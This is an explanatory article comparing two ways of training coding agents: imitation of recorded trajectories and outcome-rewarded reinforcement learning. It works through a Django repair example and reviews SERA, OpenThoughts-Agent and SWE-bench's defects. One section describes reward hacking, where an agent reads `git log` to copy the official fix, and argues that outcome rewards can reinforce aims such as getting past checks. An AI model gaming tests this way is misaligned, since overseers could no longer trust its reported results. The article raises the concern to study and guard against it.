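# Training AI agents by imitating recorded trajectories instead of rewarding outcomes

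## Trajectories, imitation and outcome rewards

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in steps. The model writes an action, such as a command to search some files. Software around the model, called a harness or scaffold, carries out the action and returns the result, which the model reads before writing its next action. Developers mostly use two kinds of training to improve these agents. In imitation, the model learns to copy recorded runs by a person or another model. In outcome-rewarded reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task itself and learns from a score that depends on how each attempt ended, for example on whether the program it repaired now passes its tests.

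Developers of coding agents usually train them first by imitation and then with outcome rewards. Some of the reasons for stopping after imitation concern safety, and these matter most on long tasks, where people can check the least of what the agent does. The question is whether imitation alone can produce an agent as good at long tasks as one also trained with outcome rewards.

### One repair, step by step

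A user of Django, a Python toolkit for building websites, once reported that its username check accepted names ending in a line break. The cause was a single symbol. In Python's pattern language `$` matches the end of a text but also the spot just before a final line break, while `\Z` matches only the very end. The bug and its fix both appear in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). An agent's run on it might go like this:

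1. The agent receives the bug report and a copy of the code as it stood before the fix.
2. It searches the code for "UsernameValidator" and gets back the path of one file.
3. It opens the file and finds two classes, one for plain English letters and one for all alphabets, each with a pattern that ends in `$`.
4. It reasons that `$` is the culprit and replaces it with `\Z` in both classes.
5. It runs the tests for Django's login code, together with a small check of its own on a name that ends in a line break. The tests pass, and Django now rejects the name.
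6. It submits the changed lines as a patch.

A trajectory is the full record of such an attempt. It contains the instruction, the agent's reasoning, its actions (also known as tool calls) and everything the environment returned. One run of a model on a task is a rollout, and each rollout produces one trajectory. We can write a trajectory as $\tau = (x, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_T, o_T)$, where $x$ is the instruction, $a_t$ is what the agent wrote at step $t$, including its reasoning, and $o_t$ is what the environment returned.

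This example is short. In *SWE-Master*, an openly published recipe for training a software-repair agent, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that most of the successful trajectories they collected took between 20 and 60 steps, and that the success rate fell as the number of steps rose. The length of a task is called its horizon. Some researchers measure it in steps and others in the time a skilled person would need. These can differ widely, since an agent may take forty steps on a ten-minute job.

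### What imitation does with the trajectory

This kind of imitation is a form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), further training in which a model learns to predict the text of given examples. The model or person that produces the example trajectories is the teacher, and the model being trained is the student. Robotics researchers call the same procedure behaviour cloning.

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training loss adds up how unlikely the student found each token that the teacher actually wrote. In the notation of Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, it comes to this for one trajectory:

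$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{m_t} \log \pi_\theta\left(a_{t,j} \mid s_t,\, a_{t,<j}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the student with adjustable parameters $\theta$, $a_{t,j}$ is the $j$-th of the $m_t$ tokens in the teacher's action at step $t$, and $s_t$ is everything recorded before that action. A token adds about 0.01 to the loss if the student gave it a probability of 0.99, and about 4.6 if the student gave it 0.01. Training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the loss. On the Django trajectory, this makes the student more likely to search for the class name after seeing only the bug report, more likely to type `\Z` after seeing the two patterns, and so on through the submission.

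The sum runs over the agent's tokens only. The file path, the contents of the file and the test log stay in $s_t$ as input to the student, but developers mask them out of the loss because the harness supplies that text and the student never has to write it. Training on it would teach the student to predict what a test log contains, when the useful skill is to run the tests and read the log. Song and colleagues apply the mask for this reason, and they also apply it in their RL stage.

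Before training, they also discarded every trajectory whose patch had failed. This step, called success filtering or rejection sampling, uses outcomes to select the examples the agent imitates.

### What outcome-rewarded training does

Outcome-rewarded RL needs no recorded run. It needs a task, a working environment and a way to score the end result. The quantity to maximise is the expected final reward over the model's own rollouts:

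$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q,\ \tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(\tau, x)\right]$$

The task $x$ comes from a collection $q$, the model itself produces the trajectory $\tau$, and $R$ is 1 if the trajectory solved the task and 0 otherwise. For software repair, Song and colleagues set $R$ to 1 only when the patch passes both the tests that failed before the fix and should now pass, and the tests that passed before and should still pass.

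The tests show whether an attempt passed but not how to improve it, so the training algorithm has to learn by comparing attempts. In a widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model attempts the same task several times. Song and colleagues use groups of four. Suppose two attempts at the Django bug correct both classes and pass, a third corrects only one class and fails, and a fourth edits the wrong file and fails. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the other three. The two that passed get 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67, and the two that failed get −0.67. The update then raises the probability of every token in the successful attempts and lowers the probability of every token in the failed ones, in proportion to the advantage, with a cap on how much one update can change them. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues,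 2026) gives the more common form, in which the algorithm subtracts the average of the whole group and also divides by the spread of its rewards.

If all four attempts at a task pass, or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task. The procedure also assigns credit to whole attempts, so it reinforces a pointless detour in a successful run as much as the step that fixed the bug. Li and colleagues call the signal sparse because it provides one number for a trajectory of dozens of steps, whereas SFT has a target at every token.

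Scoring the end result also takes judgement that isn't obvious from the formula. Early in their RL stage, Song and colleagues saw about 20% of attempts run out of budget, often because the model kept writing and rewriting tests and never submitted. They found that 24.3% of the abandoned patches solved the task, so they began to score whatever patch existed when the budget ran out, at half reward. If the fourth attempt above had reached a correct fix in this way, its reward would have been 0.5 and its advantage about −0.17, so the update would still have made it slightly less likely.

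RL is on-policy, meaning that the student trains on situations it reached itself. Plain imitation is off-policy, because all the training situations are ones the teacher reached. If the student makes a mistake the teacher never made, it ends up in a situation its training did not include. This gap between the situations the teacher reached and those the student reaches is called covariate shift. On-policy distillation falls between the two methods. The student acts, and the teacher's token probabilities at each step serve as the training signal. This requires access to those probabilities, which, as Li and colleagues note, the makers of closed models do not provide.

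### Why give up outcome rewards

The reward in the Django example depends only on the tests. Suppose the copy of the code comes with its full history, including the later change in which Django's developers fixed the bug. An agent can print that history with the command `git log`, copy the fix and submit it. It gets a reward of 1, the same as for an honest repair, and the update makes it more likely to look up the answer next time. Over thousands of tasks, training reinforces whatever passes the tests. Researchers call this reward hacking and take precautions against it. Song and colleagues block `git log` and `git show` in training and return a warning when the model tries them. According to *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI's guide to its own runs of a coding test, the research institute's staff delete all history later than the bug report and cut off network access. These precautions address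 loopholes that people had already noticed. A task that takes an agent hours leaves room for many more, and fewer people will read the record closely enough to spot them.

The larger worry is that outcome rewards favour any internal tendency that raises the score, whether or not the developers intended it. A model could learn to aim at fixing the bug, passing the check, or getting past whatever stands between it and the score. As long as these aims lead to the same result in training, they earn the same reward, but they may lead to different behaviour once the agent works on its own. This is an argument about what could happen, and blocked commands are only weak evidence for it, but it explains why someone might accept a less capable agent to avoid outcome rewards entirely.

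Imitation seems to have advantages over rewarding outcomes. It trains the student only toward what the teacher did, so it doesn't reinforce shortcuts that appear in no demonstration, and people can inspect the demonstrations before training begins. The obvious weakness is that the student can learn any shortcuts the teacher did take. Builders of coding agents now commonly take demonstrations from other language models, as Song and colleagues did with MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6, and much of the best demonstration data comes from models that were themselves trained with outcome rewards.

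Training agents by imitation may fall short in more than one way. The student may make an early mistake and never recover, because the demonstrations didn't show it how. It may do well on tasks like those demonstrated but badly on tasks unlike them (out-of-distribution tasks). Or it may succeed only because training still relied on outcome rewards, either to filter the demonstrations by success or to train the teacher.

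### The two benchmarks and their defects

Most of the numbers in this dispute come from two agent benchmarks. The more important is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI published it in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an older set and removed those with unfair tests or unclear descriptions. The agent sees the report and the code but not the tests used to grade its work. Its resolve rate is the share of tasks on which its final patch passes every test.

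In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. Its engineers had audited the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs, and found that 59.4% of them had serious faults in the tests or the description. Some tests were too narrow. For example, the tests for one task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function named `get_annotation`. The problem description never mentions that name, so a correct solution that calls the function anything else fails. Other tests checked for repairs that the description never requested. The faulty problems found in this harder subset make up about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%. If nobody could solve them fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

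OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem text, for at least some tasks. One of these tasks is the Django bug above. Given only its identification number, Gemini 3 Flash produced the new pattern and the exact line numbers of the change.

Epoch AI once described the benchmark's error rate as relatively low, at 5 to 10%, but by September 2026 it labelled the benchmark "Flawed". The other two verdicts in its auditing programme, which Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* that October, are "verified" and "not enough info". There is no clean replacement either. OpenAI had recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, but in July 2026 it estimated that about 30% of that set's tasks were broken too.

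Patches that pass the tests are also not always good enough for a project to accept. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, paid four maintainers of three of the projects to review patches that had already passed. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reported that the maintainers would have rejected about half. They also rejected 32% of the human patches their projects had already accepted. After METR adjusted for that strictness, their approval rate was still about 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. Some of the rejected patches did not fix the bug at all. This affects training as well as scoring, because outcome-rewarded RL on software tasks uses the same kind of tests to set rewards.

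The benchmark can still support a comparison between two training methods if the starting model, tasks and harness are the same, but a resolve rate of 60% does not mean that an agent can do 60% of a programmer's repairs. The Decoder reported an Epoch AI finding that changing the harness alone can move a model's score by 11 to 15 points. Song and colleagues' student model reached 57.8% after imitation and 61.4% after further training with RL. These two scores are comparable because they come from the same harness and the same base model, whose memory of the benchmark, if it had any, was common to both stages. The gap of 3.6 points is 18 tasks, which is not large beside the standard error of about 2.2 points for a single score of 60% on 500 tasks. The 6.2% listed for the untrained base model comes from a different harness, so the size of the jump to 57.8% is less certain, though a harness effect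 of the size Epoch AI measured would not account for most of it.

The other benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, tests agents in a command-line terminal on a wider range of tasks than code repair. Its makers put each task through an average of three hours of human review and had an adversarial agent try to cheat on it. In *Every Benchmark is Broken*, the blogger jonathanpgabor had Claude Opus 4.5 rate from 1 to 5 how thoroughly each task's tests covered its instructions. Fifteen tasks scored 3 or lower, and the blogger judged that tasks with ratings that low had genuine faults.

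## The case that imitation is enough

People who think imitation is enough can point to coding agents built from Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes one trained with RL alone, which solved 42.2% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt per task. Within a year, three projects had trained the same starting model on recorded trajectories, with no RL stage, and reported 49.5%, 54.0% and 59.4%.

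Part of the explanation is that a student can learn a lot from one run. In the dataset behind Together AI's *CoderForge-Preview* (2026), the teacher wrote about 11,000 tokens per trajectory, and the student learns from each of those tokens. Under RL, a weak model fails most of its attempts and so gets very little signal. Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) warn in *SERA* that such a model will improve slowly or not at all. They also found that much of the value of a trajectory lies in the reasoning the teacher writes between its actions. When they removed the reasoning from 4,200 trajectories and kept only the tool calls, their student's score fell from 41.0% to 23.0%, slightly below the starting model's 24.4%.

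Imitation also avoids most of the work of designing a reward and building environments for running tests. In *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) gathered more than 180,000 tasks from public code projects. Only 13,500 of them, about 7%, had working environments and could have been used for test-based RL, but the researchers obtained usable demonstrations for 150,000. They still had to delete each project's later history so that the teacher model couldn't copy the official fix.

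The last argument for imitation is that it needs less infrastructure than RL. RL has to run thousands of software environments during training, in step with updates to the model's parameters. With imitation, a team can generate the trajectories once, store them, and train with standard software. Shen and colleagues, a team of one researcher, two engineers and two advisors, chose imitation partly because they could not have managed the RL infrastructure. *SWE-Lego* (2026) makes the same case for "a lightweight SFT-only approach" over pipelines that combine several kinds of training.

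### SERA: demonstrations from any repository

SERA comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute. Its main contribution is a way to produce demonstrations from a single repository (a project's collection of code) without running any tests. The teacher is an openly available model, GLM-4.5-Air or the larger GLM-4.6. The procedure goes like this:

1. The pipeline picks a function in the repository and one of 51 general kinds of bug. It tells the teacher that a bug of this kind lies somewhere downstream of the function, though nobody has checked that it does. The teacher explores the code for up to 115 steps and changes something. Often the change is a tidier structure or better documentation and doesn't repair a fault.
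2. The teacher judges whether its change fits the request. If it doesn't, the pipeline tries again with another kind of bug, up to three times. This happens in about 2% of runs.
3. The teacher reads its own trajectory and writes a pull request, the description a programmer attaches to a proposed change.
4. The teacher starts again on the original code with only the pull request to go on, and tries to reproduce the change.
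5. The pipeline compares the two patches line by line.

The comparison in the last step is a recall score,

$$r = \frac{|P_2 \cap P_1|}{|P_1|}$$

where $P_1$ is the set of lines changed in the exploratory run and $P_2$ the set changed in the reproduction. If the exploratory run changed ten lines and the reproduction contains six of them, $r$ is 0.6. Shen and colleagues call this soft verification. They argue that a demonstration is worth copying for the skills in it, such as interpreting a vague request, finding the right file and turning an intention into an edit, and that these skills are there even when the final patch is imperfect. They found no clear benefit from a stricter threshold at the scales they tried, and trained their final model on reproduction runs without applying the check.

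The pipeline is not entirely separate from the benchmark, because in step 3 Shen and colleagues show the teacher a real pull request from SWE-bench Verified as an example. They state that the training data contains no information about the benchmark's bugs, and the teacher probably learns little more than the format from the example, but using a pull request from elsewhere would have removed the doubt.

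Shen and colleagues ran the procedure over 121 Python repositories and trained Qwen3-32B for three passes over 25,224 reproduction runs by GLM-4.6. (The abstract's figure of 200,000 trajectories is the whole released collection, which covers both kinds of run and both teachers.) Qwen3-32B natively reads at most 32,768 tokens at a time, and roughly a quarter of the trajectories are longer than that. With 3,000 examples, the student scored 37.5% when trained on randomly cut trajectories, 40.6% when trained on complete ones that fitted, and 43.0% when trained on ones that overflowed slightly and lost only their last few steps. Shen and colleagues suspect that longer runs come from harder tasks and that the final steps are mostly the routine of submitting. They therefore added cut trajectories to their final dataset if at least about 88% of their steps fitted.

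The resulting model, SERA-32B, scored 49.5% on SWE-bench Verified with a 32,000-token context and 54.2% with a 64,000-token context, averaged over three runs. At 32,000 tokens, it scored well above the two RL-trained agents built on the same starting model, DeepSWE (42.2%) and SkyRL-Agent (39.4%), and within the margin of error of Devstral-Small-2 (50.0%), a strong 24-billion-parameter coding model. The paper's claim to match Devstral-Small-2 holds only at this length. Devstral-Small-2 reached 59.1% with 64,000 tokens and 68.0% with 256,000. Shen and colleagues attribute the gap to SERA-32B's lack of reinforcement learning and of training on longer contexts, but their results can't separate the two effects.

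### What SERA cost

The headline cost is about $2,000, which is 960 hours on an Nvidia H100 processor at $2 an hour. That is a fair figure for beating the earlier open-source agents. In the paper's cost table, $1,382 spent on GLM-4.5-Air trajectories and training yields a score of 44.0%, and $2,987 yields 46.6%, so $2,000 should yield about 45%. Shen and colleagues also attach the $2,000 to the 49.5% model, but at their price of about $0.17 per GLM-4.6 trajectory, including training, 25,224 trajectories come to roughly $4,300. That is still cheap, but it is twice the advertised figure.

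The claim that SERA is 26 times cheaper than RL is based on the estimated cost of matching one RL system, SkyRL-Agent, which took 4,601 H100-hours, or $9,202, to reach 39.4%. Shen and colleagues fitted a curve to SERA's scores at different budgets and estimated that it would reach 39.4% for $352. Its measured scores were 38.9% for $280 and 39.7% for $560. A straight line between those two points puts 39.4% at about $465, which makes SERA about 20 times cheaper. Ignoring scores, SERA's total cost of $1,920 is 4.8 times lower than SkyRL-Agent's.

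All of these ratios leave out the cost of creating the teacher, which its developers had already paid. The advantage is real for a team that can download a better model than the one it wants to build. The same fitted curve is much less reliable further out. It levels off at about 70%, about 20 points above the teacher's own score at that context length. The paper's estimates of the cost of matching Devstral-Small-2 range from $6,000 to $47,000.

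### Can a student beat its teacher on one codebase?

*SERA*'s boldest claim is that a student can match or exceed its teacher on a particular repository for about $1,300. This is plausible because the teacher knows a codebase only from the files it opens during a task, whereas a student trained on thousands of runs in that codebase already knows something about it before it starts. A company could train such a student on private code that no outside developer has seen.

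To test the idea, Shen and colleagues took the three largest projects in SWE-bench Verified: Django, the mathematics library Sympy and the documentation tool Sphinx. They ran their pipeline at five points in each project's history and trained a separate student on 8,000 trajectories per project, all from GLM-4.5-Air. The price is about right, since 8,000 trajectories cost between $730 and $1,500 at the paper's rates, depending on who runs the teacher. The scores depend on how much the models can read at once:

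| Project (tasks) | Student, 32K tokens | Teacher, 32K tokens | Student, 64K tokens | Teacher, 64K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Django (231) | 52.2% | 51.2% | 56.6% | 58.6% |
| Sympy (75) | 51.1% | 48.9% | 48.0% | 56.0% |
| Sphinx (44) | 37.1% | 43.5% | 35.6% | 48.9% |

With 32,000 tokens of context, the student scores higher than its teacher on two of the three projects, but the margins are within the run-to-run variation. With 64,000 tokens, it scores lower on all three. Shen and colleagues attribute the second result to training only on shorter contexts. In reviewing their own statistics, they report low confidence in the claim that the student matches its teacher.

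The shorter-context scores have another problem. Shen and colleagues tried three ways of filtering the training data for each project, and the table above shows the best result for each. They chose the filters using scores on the same tasks used to report the result, which tends to inflate the best score. With no extra filter, the student scored 49.9%, 46.7% and 32.3%, below the teacher every time.

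The better-supported finding is that specialised data is more efficient. A student model needed 8,000 Django trajectories to reach the teacher's level on Django tasks, and 16,000 general ones weren't enough. But Shen and colleagues caution that all three projects are public and were probably in Qwen3-32B's training data. Nobody has tested the method on private code.

### OpenThoughts-Agent: which demonstrations to copy

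SERA's students learned only to change Python code. If imitation is to replace outcome rewards in general, it has to produce agents that can do many kinds of task, so the central problem is choosing the demonstrations. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic public study of this choice. It reports more than 100 controlled experiments on a six-stage pipeline: finding tasks, mixing them, rewriting them, filtering them, choosing a teacher, and filtering the teacher's trajectories. In a typical experiment, the researchers changed one stage, produced 10,000 trajectories, trained a small model (Qwen3-8B) on them, and tested it on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and on an easier set of 100 terminal tasks. They ranked the options by average score, after rescaling so that each benchmark counted equally.

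The source of the tasks mattered most. Across 95 sources, students scored from 0% to 32.3% on the SWE-bench subset and from 0.4% to 10.9% on Terminal-Bench. The best source for SWE-bench was SWE-smith, a collection made by planting bugs in working code. Students trained on it did much worse on Terminal-Bench, where the best source was questions from SuperUser, a help site for computer users. A student trained on SuperUser questions scored only 13.3% on the SWE-bench subset. So a student at this scale mostly improves at the kind of work shown in its training data. Mixing the best two to four sources lowered SWE-bench scores by a point or two but improved results on the terminal tasks considerably.

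Later stages had smaller effects. Having a language model rewrite the tasks, for example to make them harder or add constraints, gave no reliable gain over leaving them unchanged. Selecting tasks on which GPT-5 wrote long answers, a rough sign of difficulty, added about 3 points on average over random selection. Raoof and colleagues chose GLM-4.7 as the teacher even though stronger models were available.

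Raoof and colleagues compared three rules for filtering the trajectories. The best was to discard any with fewer than five turns, where a turn is one action by the model and the environment's reply. The student trained on the remaining trajectories averaged 19.9% over the three benchmarks, compared with 18.4% when they discarded runs that had hit a time limit and 17.1% when they discarded runs in which the teacher delegated work to helper agents. Longer trajectories contain more text, so the gain might have come from more training, but they report that it persisted when they matched the number of tokens. This fits Shen and colleagues' result with slightly overlong trajectories. In both cases students learned more from runs that took more work, although five turns is very few for a long task.

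Raoof and colleagues found that more demonstrations did not keep improving scores. They first had the teacher attempt the same tasks repeatedly. Going from about 31,600 to 100,000 trajectories this way changed scores by +3 points on the SWE-bench subset and −2 on Terminal-Bench, both within the margin of error. The students had run out of new tasks to learn from. One of the four sources, a question site about the cryptocurrency Tezos, had only 997 distinct ones. Adding lower-ranked sources didn't help either, and with sixteen sources the scores fell.

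Having a language model rewrite the 997 Tezos tasks into more than 21,000 variants did help. With the rewritten tasks included, going from 31,600 to 100,000 trajectories added 7.7 points on the SWE-bench subset and 5.0 on Terminal-Bench. This is slightly odd, since rewriting had not helped at 10,000 trajectories and the variants contain no new underlying problems. Raoof and colleagues propose that a lack of variety in the task descriptions limits performance only once the dataset is large.

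After training on the final 100,000 trajectories, Qwen3-32B averaged 44.8% across seven benchmarks, up from 22.8% before this training. Nemotron-Terminal-32B, the best previous model trained on open data, averaged 40.9%. Two of the benchmarks were the full versions of SWE-bench Verified, where the trained Qwen3-32B scored 54.0%, and Terminal-Bench 2.0, where it scored 26.2%. The other five were not used to design the pipeline, and covered code editing, calling software functions correctly, medical records, general research questions and financial analysis.

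On the five held-out benchmarks alone, the student averaged about 47%, compared with 25% for the untrained model and 28% and 27% for DeepSWE and SkyRL-Agent, which were trained with RL. This may be the best single piece of evidence that imitation is enough, because the student improved on tasks that nobody had tuned the recipe for. It is weaker evidence against RL, because DeepSWE and SkyRL-Agent each learned from about 4,500 software tasks, while the student saw 100,000 trajectories that included general computer questions. SERA-32B, trained by imitation on code alone, averaged 28.1% over all seven benchmarks, barely above the two RL-trained models at about 27%. Breadth of data seems to explain more of this gap than the choice of training method. Raoof and colleagues also added an RL stage to a smaller model, which improved its average.

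### Larger collections and incompatible scores

Three other projects used more data than SERA and reached higher scores on SWE-bench Verified. Together AI used Qwen3-Coder-480B, a much larger openly available model, to attempt 51,000 tasks several times each, producing 258,000 trajectories at a cost of about $130,000. It then trained Qwen3-32B on the 155,000 trajectories whose patches passed the tests. The resulting model, CoderForge-Preview, solved 59.4% of the benchmark's tasks with one attempt per task.

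LogicStar's *SWE-Star* (2026) describes a student of the same size, built on the older Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and trained on 100,000 successful trajectories from Devstral-2-Small. The teacher has 24 billion parameters, fewer than the student, and scored about 60% in LogicStar's tests. The student's announced score is 57.1%, but that allows the agent up to three attempts to submit a patch. With a single attempt it scored 52.4%. LogicStar also found that the student reached about 40% after only 800 trajectories, stalled, and then improved far more slowly up to 100,000. The company guesses that the model first learns to use the tools and the harness, and only later gets better at fixing bugs. If so, part of the rapid early improvement that makes imitation seem to need so little data comes from learning to operate the software.

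Ludwig and colleagues at Nvidia relied on tests even less than Ai2 did. In the first of two training stages, which they call SWE-ZERO, the teacher (again Qwen3-Coder-480B) could read and edit code but not run it. They threw out the 35% of trajectories in which it tried to run code, and trained on 300,000 of the rest. In the second stage, SWE-HERO, they added 13,200 trajectories from a normal environment where the teacher could run tests. They didn't check whether these had solved their tasks, since the set was small. The final 32-billion-parameter student scored 62.2%, and one less than half its size scored 60.8%. The larger one scored 57.7% when it couldn't run code during the benchmark. Although all the demonstrations were in Python, it solved 44.1% of a benchmark in other programming languages, where its teacher solved 54.7%.

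These scores are not directly comparable, as the differences in protocol show:

| Agent | Reported by | Starting model | Training | Evaluation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | Together AI | Qwen3-32B | RL only | one attempt | 42.2% |
| SERA-32B | Shen and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | imitation, 25,000 trajectories | 32K or 64K tokens of context, mean of three runs | 49.5% or 54.2% |
| OpenThinkerAgent-32B | Raoof and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | imitation, 100,000 trajectories | better of two harnesses | 54.0% |
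| CoderForge-Preview | Together AI | Qwen3-32B | imitation, 155,000 trajectories | one attempt, trained on up to 128K tokens | 59.4% |
| SWE-Star-32B | LogicStar | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | imitation, 100,000 trajectories | one attempt or up to three, with internet access | 52.4% or 57.1% |
| SWE-Hero-32B | Ludwig and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | imitation, 313,000 trajectories | 128K tokens of context, mean of three runs | 62.2% |

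The same untrained model, Qwen3-32B, scores 24.4% in Shen and colleagues' tests, 29.1% in Raoof and colleagues', and 36.4% in Together AI's. Over these baselines, the three imitation recipes gained 25.1, 24.9 and 23.0 points respectively. Most of the ten-point spread between SERA-32B and CoderForge-Preview may therefore come from how the teams ran the benchmark, and a collection that cost $130,000 produced about the same gain as one that cost a few thousand. DeepSWE, which was trained with RL, gains 13 points over the same model in Raoof and colleagues' table, so imitation alone is well ahead of RL alone from this starting point.

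However, developers almost never have to choose between the two methods on those terms, since RL usually follows imitation, as it did for Song and colleagues. The results here support starting with imitation when training a small model, because it is cheaper and more convenient. They don't show whether RL could add anything afterward.

### Small students, short tasks

Nearly all of these students have 32 billion parameters or fewer. One exception is in *OpenHands trajectories with Qwen3 Coder 480B*, where the cloud company Nebius fine-tuned a 235-billion-parameter model on filtered trajectories. It scored 61.7%, no better than Nvidia's 32-billion-parameter student. CoderForge-Preview, SWE-Hero-32B and the Nebius model all imitated the same teacher and scored between 59% and 62%, while Ludwig and colleagues measured the teacher at 69.6%. Protocols differ here too, but the results are what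 one would expect if the teacher sets the limit and a larger student can't raise it much.

The tasks are also short. Successful runs in Together AI's collection averaged 48 to 56 steps. Nvidia's mostly took 20 to 60 steps when the teacher could run tests, and only 10 to 30 in the far larger set where it couldn't. Several teams stopped any run at around 100 steps. Keeping only the successful runs shortens the demonstrations further, because failed runs in Together AI's data averaged 61 to 72 steps. A student trained this way gets few examples of long successful runs, and nobody has shown how one performs over several hundred steps.

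Agents trained by imitation are sensitive to the setting they learned in. Together AI generated all its data with one harness and warns that a model trained on it may do worse with another harness, or when a user interrupts with new instructions. Shen and colleagues saw a small example when they connected SERA to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The model kept trying to call a "submit" command that existed in its training harness but not in Claude Code.

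Several of the teams with the best imitation results expect to need RL eventually. Together AI plans to apply it to its fine-tuned model. LogicStar's student solved 75.5% of the tasks at least once in sixteen attempts. The company considers this a promising sign for RL, because the model can often find a solution but doesn't choose it reliably. Shen and colleagues write that a student's ability is largely limited by its teacher's, and that RL may be the only way forward for the strongest models, which have no better model to copy. No developer is publicly known to have trained a frontier agent by imitation alone.

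## The case that outcome rewards are needed

The main argument for outcome rewards is that the strongest models have no better model to copy. A student that imitates its teacher perfectly becomes only as good as the teacher. Outcome rewards don't compare the student to a teacher. If the student succeeds by doing something its teacher would never have done, training makes the student more likely to do it again.

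*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) accepts that imitating people is enough to reproduce many human abilities to a competent level, but argues that imitation alone probably can't produce superhuman ability on many important tasks. One reason is that developers have used, or soon will use, most of the human data good enough to improve a strong agent. Another is that human data can't contain theorems and scientific breakthroughs that don't exist yet. Silver and Sutton want agents to generate their own data by acting in an environment, because they expect any fixed procedure for producing synthetic data to fall behind quickly as the agent improves.

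One of their main examples is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that proves theorems in a formal language that software can check. It began with about 100,000 proofs written by people, and its RL algorithm then generated 100 million more by trial and error against the proof checker. It became the first program to win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Theorem proving offers close to the best possible conditions for RL, since a proof checker accepts only valid proofs, while software tests pass many patches that METR's maintainers would have rejected. AlphaProof also started from human proofs, so it is better evidence for adding RL to imitation than for dropping demonstrations. Silver has since started a company, Ineffable Intelligence, which uses no human data according to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, so he now has a commercial interest in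 the argument.

The essay's argument about copying people also applies to coding agents, most of which copy other models, because a stored set of model trajectories is as fixed as a collection of human proofs.

### What the ceiling is

Suppose a teacher produces unlimited trajectories, nobody filters them, and the student can learn them perfectly. The average of the imitation loss $L(\theta)$ then splits into two parts:

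$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_E}\left[L(\theta)\right] = H + \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_E(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\right]$$

Here $\pi_E$ is the teacher, and $H$ is the teacher's randomness, which the student can't affect. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities for the next action are from the teacher's, and is zero only when they are identical. The loss is therefore lowest when the student matches the teacher's probabilities in every situation the teacher reaches. The student then produces the same trajectories at the same rates and solves the same share of tasks.

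The reward $R$ does not appear in this formula. If the teacher corrects only one of the two Django patterns 30% of the time, the ideal student does so 30% of the time too, and a student that always corrected both would have a higher loss. The RL objective $J(\theta)$, by contrast, is highest when the student always corrects both patterns, whether or not anyone has demonstrated that.

RL also has limits. It can only reinforce what the student already does at least occasionally, so a fix the student never attempts earns no reward. The source of the reward matters too. Silver and Sutton point out that when human raters judge an agent's actions in advance, the agent can't discover strategies the raters undervalue. They argue that only signals from the environment, such as exam results for a tutoring agent, remove this limit.

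### Ways around the ceiling

The ceiling applies to a single teacher copied as it is, and developers can raise it without any RL, for example by combining teachers. If two teachers each solve 60% of a set of tasks but fail on different ones, they may solve 75% between them, and a student trained on both teachers' successes could in principle match that. In *SWE-TRACE*, Han, Xie and colleagues (2026) combined successful runs from Claude and MiniMax 2.5. They found that strong closed models often planned long repairs more cleanly, while open models worked in more varied ways. Song and colleagues also used two teachers. Neither paper shows a student outperforming either of its teachers.

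Success filtering also raises the level a student can reach, because the student copies only the teacher's successful runs. Tasks that the teacher always fails still contribute nothing. Han and colleagues also selected at every step. The teacher proposes several actions with different purposes, such as locating the fault or editing the code. A checking program with access to the hidden tests and the location of the correct repair scores each action for progress and penalizes repetition and wasted tokens. The run then continues with the best action. The resulting run can be better than any the teacher would have produced alone. Compared with training on ordinary successful runs, training on these runs raised a 30-billion-parameter student from 56.4% to 59.2% on SWE-bench Verified and a 4-billion-parameter student from 33.6% to 37.8%. The students also used 29% and 22% fewer tokens.

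A student can sometimes beat its teacher by being more consistent. If the teacher takes the right action 70% of the time and makes scattered mistakes otherwise, a student that always chooses its most likely action will be right every time. A student may also beat its teacher by specialising in a narrow domain, though SERA's students never clearly did so on single codebases.

All of these are one-off gains. To go further, a developer needs new demonstrations from a better teacher. For the strongest model, the only candidate is an improved version of itself. A developer who repeatedly has a model attempt tasks, keeps the successful runs and trains on them is doing something close to RL.

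### Reinforcement learning after imitation

Nebius tried a version of this with no outside teacher, described in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova et al., 2025). The researchers started with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model that often wrote badly formatted commands. They ran it ten times on each of 7,249 tasks and kept the 6,548 runs that passed the tests, about 9%. They then trained the model on these runs for one pass, masking any step whose command had caused a formatting error.

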